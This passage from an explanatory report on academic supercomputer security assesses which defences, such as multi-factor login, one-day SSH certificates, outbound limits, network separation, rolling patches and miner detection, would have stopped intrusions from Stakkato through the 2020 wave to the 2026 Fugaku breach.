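The supply figures support this second view. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and it estimates that most AI computing probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. RIKYU is equivalent to about 3,900 H100s,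 so Broadcom shipped that much computing power roughly every four hours.

For general-purpose models, hijacked public machines add little risk. The risk is harder to dismiss when someone wants a narrow biological model and can't rent GPUs without attracting attention. The number of such people depends largely on how carefully cloud companies check their customers. In 2023, Janet Egan and Heim proposed that providers verify the identity of anyone buying large amounts of AI computing, as banks do with new clients. If providers adopted strict checks and extended them to small customers, a stolen academic login would become more valuable, because the computing centre has already vetted the account's owner.

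## What centres changed and which incidents the changes would have stopped

Centres that closed in May 2020 began by cancelling every login and cleaning their machines. Changes to how users log in took longer and spread unevenly. The strongest change, requiring a second proof of identity at login, would probably have stopped most of the 2020 wave of intrusions. It would not have kept the intruder out of Fugaku, because he didn't come in through a user's account.

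### New keys and clean machines

An intruder who has had root access may have copied every private key and left a hidden way back in. Before it reopens, a centre therefore has to reinstall its software from a clean copy and then cancel all passwords and keys. The reinstall has to come first, because an altered SSH program that is still running will record the new passwords too.

In June 2020, Kranzlmüller said that all LRZ users would need new passwords and keys, and that staff had to reinstall the machines and start them up in stages. He also planned to admit users only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. at first, so that staff could watch the systems more closely. That is an easy precaution, though inconvenient for researchers in other time zones.

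Isambard's operators forced key changes even though they had found no evidence of an intruder. According to HPC-UK's meeting notes, they scrambled the passwords on one part of the machine and had to update logins by hand. Another part, which was harder to change, stayed offline until they had patched it.

These steps remove intruders but do little to stop them from returning. In 2004, Stakkato came back to NSC within days, apparently with a newly issued password.

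Some of the cleaning can become routine. In *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture*, Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) suggest restarting compute nodes after each job and checking that critical files haven't changed. A program can do this by comparing each file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with an earlier one. An altered SSH program would have a different hash. The centre needs to keep the original hashes somewhere an intruder with root on a node can't edit them.

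If a node restarts after every job and each restart takes ten minutes, it loses about 14% of its time when running one-hour jobs but less than 1% when running 24-hour jobs. A centre with many short jobs might reasonably restart nodes once a day instead.

### A second factor at login

The usual second factor is a one-time code from a phone. The phone and the centre's login server share a secret number, and each combines it with the current time to produce the same six-digit code, which typically changes every 30 seconds. Someone who has copied a private key that has no passphrase still has to guess the code, with about one chance in a million per attempt.

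Multi-factor authentication blocks the way the 2020 intrusions spread. Guo and colleagues call it a proven way to reduce the risk of unauthorised access.

According to the HPC-UK notes, American centres already used two-factor authentication widely by May 2020. None of the national centres known to have closed that month was American. This is weak evidence that a second factor works, because the intruders may have started among European collaborators.

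KIT followed with a second factor in August 2020, and ARCHER2 requires one today. Teramae, Kigoshi and Date report in *Operation of Multi-Factor Authentication on SQUID* that Osaka University's SQUID supercomputer has required a password and a one-time code since it opened in May 2021. Toda, Tohyama and colleagues report in *Deployment of Open OnDemand and multi-factor authentication with Keycloak* that Kyoto University made a second factor compulsory on a new web portal to its supercomputer. Kyoto also wanted to make access easier, because its older web interface still required every user to create and register an SSH key pair, a burden for an undergraduate who needs the machine for one project.

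Fugaku's login nodes seem not to have required a one-time code. The only setup steps in RIKEN's startup guide are installing a browser certificate for the Fugaku website and registering an SSH key for the login nodes. TechRadar reports that somebody tried to get into Fugaku with stolen credentials on 13 November. If the guide was still accurate then, a stolen key without a passphrase would have been enough to log in.

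Even with a second factor, an intruder with root on a machine the user passes through can take over an open session, or capture a code and use it within seconds. But he has to be present when the user logs in, which is much slower than copying 430 files.

The login server is another weak point. It has to hold the same secret numbers as the phones, so an intruder who reads its database can generate everybody's codes. At Fugaku, the intruder reached the system that authenticates users. Physical security keys avoid this problem because the server stores only the public half of a key pair. HPCwire (2023) names the University of Texas at Austin among the centres using two-factor login, and reports that attendees at a 2022 workshop thought it was a start but that centres could do more.

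### The objection from people who automate their research

On 26 May 2020, while many European machines were still closed, 28 people joined an online meeting of research software engineers who work on British supercomputers. One agenda item was whether requiring a second login factor was an overkill response that "may cause too much pain and stymie research". According to the HPC-UK notes, it seemed reasonable because so many researchers have accounts on several systems, and a second factor limits an intruder's movement between them.

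The harder problem was software that logs in by itself, such as AiiDA and FireWorks, which manage long chains of calculations, and Ansible, which configures many machines from one place. A materials scientist may use a program like AiiDA to submit thousands of simulations, check on them every few minutes and fetch the results overnight. Large data transfers posed the same problem. People had often relied on an SSH agent, which keeps an unlocked key in memory so the user types the passphrase only once, but this no longer works in the same way with one-time codes.

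The engineers were right about the cost. KIT's users lost exactly these workflows when it reopened without key logins that June. The meeting raised several ways round the problem:

| Alternative | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SSH multiplexing | The user logs in once, and later connections share the open one | Anyone who controls the user's computer can share it too |
| SSH proxy | The user logs in once with a second factor and receives a temporary key | The key works for a thief until it expires |
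| Workflow nodes | The automation runs on a machine inside the cluster, so it doesn't log in from outside | Awkward for work that spans several centres |
| SSH certificates | The centre signs a user's key and sets an expiry date | Whoever steals the signing key can issue certificates |
| Federated login (Jisc's Assent) | The user's home university vouches for them | A stolen university login may open the supercomputer |
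| Google's BeyondCorp | Software checks the user and device on every request, wherever it comes from | Needs information about computers that the centre doesn't manage |

None of these changes solves the problem of automated jobs. A program that runs unattended needs a credential that works without a human present, and an intruder who controls the same computer can use that credential too. A centre can only restrict what the credential does, where it works from and how long it lasts. For example, SSH lets an administrator tie a key to one command and one network address, and a key that can only fetch results from one folder is of little use to an intruder. KIT has used this approach for automated jobs, with staff approving each key.

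The meeting also proposed an event to bring the makers of workflow tools together with the engineers. The proposal was probably the most useful outcome, because a tool that can request a temporary key itself saves its users most of the trouble.

### Credentials that expire

An ordinary SSH key works until somebody removes its public half from the server, which may never happen. With a certificate, the centre uses its own key to sign the user's public key, together with a username and an expiry time. The server accepts any certificate that has a valid signature and hasn't expired, so it doesn't need a list of each user's keys.

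The American centre NERSC issues temporary login keys through a service called sshproxy. The user enters a password and a one-time code, and a small program downloads a key that works for 24 hours by default. Automated workflows can use the key until it expires without the user having to enter another code.

RIKEN blocked outside access to Fugaku at 04:30 on 14 November. If all the outside centres had accepted only one-day keys, every key the intruder had copied by then would have expired by 04:30 on 15 November, about six hours before RIKEN notified the other Japanese centres and almost twelve hours before it emailed users. He could still have used the newest keys for up to a day, but most of the 430 would have already expired when he copied them.

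The signing key then needs to be on a separate, closely guarded machine, because an intruder who reached it could log in as anyone.

#### Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025, uses short-lived credentials for ordinary users. Sadaf Alam, Christopher Woods and colleagues described the design in 2024. Researchers sign in through a federated login, usually with their own university account, and must pass a multi-factor check. A program on the user's computer then fetches an SSH certificate that expires within a day. Permissions depend on the person's role in a project and expire after a set time.

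Relying on university logins deals with forgotten accounts, which a second factor alone does not. A researcher who leaves the university normally loses the supercomputer account too, without anyone at the centre having to notice. But the centre then depends on how carefully hundreds of universities manage their own accounts. Isambard-AI hasn't reported a break-in, but it is too new for that to be much evidence about the design.

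### Limits on connections out of the cluster

Firewalls at research centres mostly filter incoming traffic, as Fugaku's did in 2021. Stricter centres also block outgoing connections except to approved destinations, such as software archives and partner institutions.

Blocking outbound connections hurts mining most, because a miner that can't reach the outside earns nothing. Allowing connections only to an approved list of outside addresses would also have stopped the relays of 2020, unless the list included one of the universities with hijacked machines.

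The drawback is that researchers can't fetch data or software from an unlisted site without asking. Centres often set up a proxy, a machine that makes outside connections on users' behalf, but Guo and colleagues warn that the proxy can be a security risk. At centres whose users move tens of terabytes a day, checking every packet would also slow the traffic. A 2025 draft of further NIST guidance suggests inspecting a copy of the traffic while the original flows through untouched. This detects a theft but doesn't block it, so someone has to respond quickly to the alarm.

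### Separating public services from the management network

Administrators run a supercomputer over a management network, which lets them switch off an unresponsive node or install a new operating system on it even if the node's own system isn't working. Guo and colleagues say that ordinary users don't need direct access to this network, and strongly recommend building a cluster with several physically separate networks.

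Fugaku was partly separated from RIKEN's other networks. RIKEN's 2021 security white paper listed an internet-facing zone, Fugaku's own network and an office network, and said that the office network and Fugaku couldn't communicate. It also described regular vulnerability scans, daily checks of important logs, and audits by outside organisations. Despite these documented measures, the intruder got from a public status page to the operations system in November 2026.

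Qazinform's *Japan suspends Fugaku supercomputer after unauthorized access, data leak feared*, citing the Japanese news agency Kyodo, reports that the compromised system was used both to access Fugaku and to manage it. If so, the separation between Fugaku and the office network was irrelevant, because the public page and the management functions were on the same side of that separation.

It is safer for an internal machine to send the figures to a web server elsewhere that cannot open a connection back. An intruder who took over that server could falsify the usage figures but couldn't reach the keys of Fugaku's users.

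The 2024 NIST guide describes administrators logging in to the public-facing login nodes and connecting from there to the management zone. If an intruder had altered the SSH program on a login node, this would give them an administrator's password. The 2025 draft is stricter and advises that administrators' routes be separate from users' routes.

### Faster patching

Centres such as Bath put off updates partly because they had to empty the machine of jobs first. A rolling upgrade can avoid this. The scheduler treats the update as a job and runs it on each node as soon as the node's current work finishes. With a 24-hour limit on jobs, as on the TSUBAME4.0 machine in Tokyo, all the nodes could have the update in about a day. With the one-week limit on Bath's Balena machine, the update would take a week, but the machine would keep working.

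Rolling upgrades work badly when an update changes the storage software, since old and new nodes may not be able to use the same disks. They also can't help with a flaw that has no patch, which Davenport suspects was the case in 2020. But faster patching would have helped in most of the cases Nixon investigated.

### Detecting miners

In 2020, LRZ relied on power use to spot miners and said it would also notice a large outgoing transfer that staff hadn't discussed with the scientists involved. It didn't say how often its monitoring missed something or raised a false alarm.

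Ankit Gangwal and colleagues at the University of Padua tested a more precise way to detect mining, using hardware performance counters, which are processor circuits that count events such as memory accesses. Mining repeats the same kind of calculation, so it leaves a recognisable pattern in the counts. In tests on two processors, their classifier told mining from other programs almost perfectly after five seconds of data.

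That result needs some caution because the tests covered the currencies that the largest mining pools were mining in 2018, and Monero changed its mining algorithm in late 2019. Supercomputers also run scientific codes that the tests didn't include.

Los Alamos researchers announced another method in 2020, which compares a program's structure with a catalogue of known programs. They reported that it identified a mining program faster and more reliably than conventional analysis, but the announced test compared one miner with one harmless program. A third method detects miners from network traffic. A Barcelona group found in 2019 that summaries of the traffic, without its contents, could reveal miners about as accurately as full inspection. This would suit a busy centre, though it could work less well against a miner that reports through relays.

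High accuracy in a test can still mean many false alarms, because almost all jobs are honest:

share of alarms that are real = miners caught ÷ (miners caught + honest jobs flagged)

Suppose a centre runs 5,000 jobs a day, one of which is a miner, and its detector catches 99% of miners but wrongly flags 1% of legitimate jobs. The detector will raise about 51 alarms a day, of which one is real. If it wrongly flags only one legitimate job in 10,000, about two alarms in three are real. Staff can reduce false alarms by learning which research programs set off the detector, since the same ones will do it every time. An intruder could then try to disguise a miner as one of those programs.

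Even a mediocre detector would probably have helped at Lengau, where users noticed the slowdown first. According to ITWeb, the minister promised to strengthen the reporting of incidents to senior managers, which matters because an alarm helps only if someone has the authority to close the machine at night.

### The American guidance

NIST has written the most detailed public guidance on securing supercomputers. Its 2024 guide, which is conceptual and not a checklist, describes the parts of a typical system and the threats to each. It concludes that the security tools suitable for supercomputers are inadequate and that best-practice standards are lacking.

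The more practical *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) followed. It adapted 60 of the 287 security controls that NIST already recommended for systems of moderate importance, for use on supercomputers. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* dates the draft to 1 May 2025 and the final version to 4 May 2026. The final version also adapts 60 controls, and its intended readers include administrators and agency programme managers.

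The draft's advice on logins is partly in line with the British engineers' position. It calls for multi-factor authentication when users enter the system and again when they change identity, for example to become an administrator, but lets them move between nodes without it if they keep the same identity. This would stop an intruder who has stolen a root password, but not one who exploits a flaw in the operating system, because the exploit bypasses the authentication prompt.

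The draft also accepts that many centres never ask logged-in users to prove their identity again, since this would interrupt long downloads and debugging. It suggests other protections, such as a screen lock on the user's computer, which keeps out a passer-by but not someone who controls that computer remotely.

The draft's advice on logging is easier to follow. Recording everything on thousands of nodes would slow them down, so the draft gives priority to the management zone, where the Fugaku intruder took the most important steps, and then to the login nodes. It also says users should be able to reach only the compute nodes the scheduler has assigned to them. This would make it harder for an intruder to do what Nixon described and search a cluster for one unpatched machine.

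NIST's publications can bind American federal agencies, but other organisations, such as universities in Germany or Japan, can choose whether to follow them.

### The measures against the incidents

The table shows whether each measure would have stopped the known incidents, assuming the centres involved had it in place and ran it properly. "Stop" means the main part of the incident would probably not have happened. "Unclear" means nobody has published enough to judge.

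| Measure | Stakkato, 2003–05 | May 2020 | Insiders | Lengau | Tianjin (alleged) | Fugaku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New keys and clean machines | Limit: he got back into NSC within days | Limit: ended access after the spread | No effect: their logins were valid | Limit: cleans up afterwards | Unclear: the seller claims he still has access | Limit: came after he had copied the keys |
| Second factor | Stop in most cases: a stolen password isn't enough | Stop in most cases: a copied key isn't enough | No effect: they could supply it | Unclear: entry route unpublished | Unclear: little use if he controlled the login server | Limit: no help at the entry, but protects other centres |
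| One-day credentials | Limit: he would have to keep stealing new ones | Limit: most copied keys would have expired | No effect: they could renew them | Unclear: entry route unpublished | Unclear: as for the second factor | Limit: most of the 430 keys would have expired |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Limit: harder to move on | Limit: harder to move on or mine | Limit: miners need an outside connection | Limit: miners need an outside connection | Limit: would obstruct a huge transfer | Limit: harder to try the keys elsewhere |
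| Separate management network | No effect: he came in as a user | No effect: they came in as users | Unclear: some were staff with wider access | Unclear: entry route unpublished | Unclear: method rests on the seller's word | Stop: closes the route from the status page |
| Faster patching | Limit: he also cracked passwords on patched machines | Unclear: the flaw is unknown | No effect: they needed no flaw | Limit: some parts no longer get patches | Unclear: no flaw named | Unclear: RIKEN hasn't said whether a patch existed |
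| Monitoring | Limit: odd logins and slowdowns exposed him | Limit: would find mining, but perhaps not key theft | Limit: would find them sooner | Limit: would find mining before users complained | Limit: 56 terabytes a day should stand out | Limit: two days was too slow to save the keys |

The second factor is rated highly because Stakkato and the 2020 intruders relied on stealing people's logins and using them elsewhere. Either could have adapted by hijacking open sessions, so "in most cases" is a judgement about how much effort they would have made, not a guarantee. The rating for separation at Fugaku is more certain because RIKEN has identified the route used.

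Mining by insiders is the hardest to stop because they had real logins and would have passed every identity check. To catch it, centres can only monitor what authorised users run and where their programs connect, as the NSF centre did when it spotted a researcher's foreign connection.

### How widely centres have adopted them

No public survey or audit from 2025 or 2026 seems to count how many academic supercomputers use these measures. The public information comes from individual centres, and those that have added a second authentication factor are more likely to write about it than those that haven't.

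In slides for a conference of supercomputer users, Guo (2024) said information is scarce partly because institutions often work in isolation, face different compliance rules, and treat some security information as too sensitive to publish. Auditors also lack a common standard. Three American weapons laboratories helped write a security baseline for one operating system used on their clusters, but most such baselines are for ordinary servers and desktops.

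Outsiders can't tell how many of the machines that accept the keys stolen from Fugaku also require a second factor.
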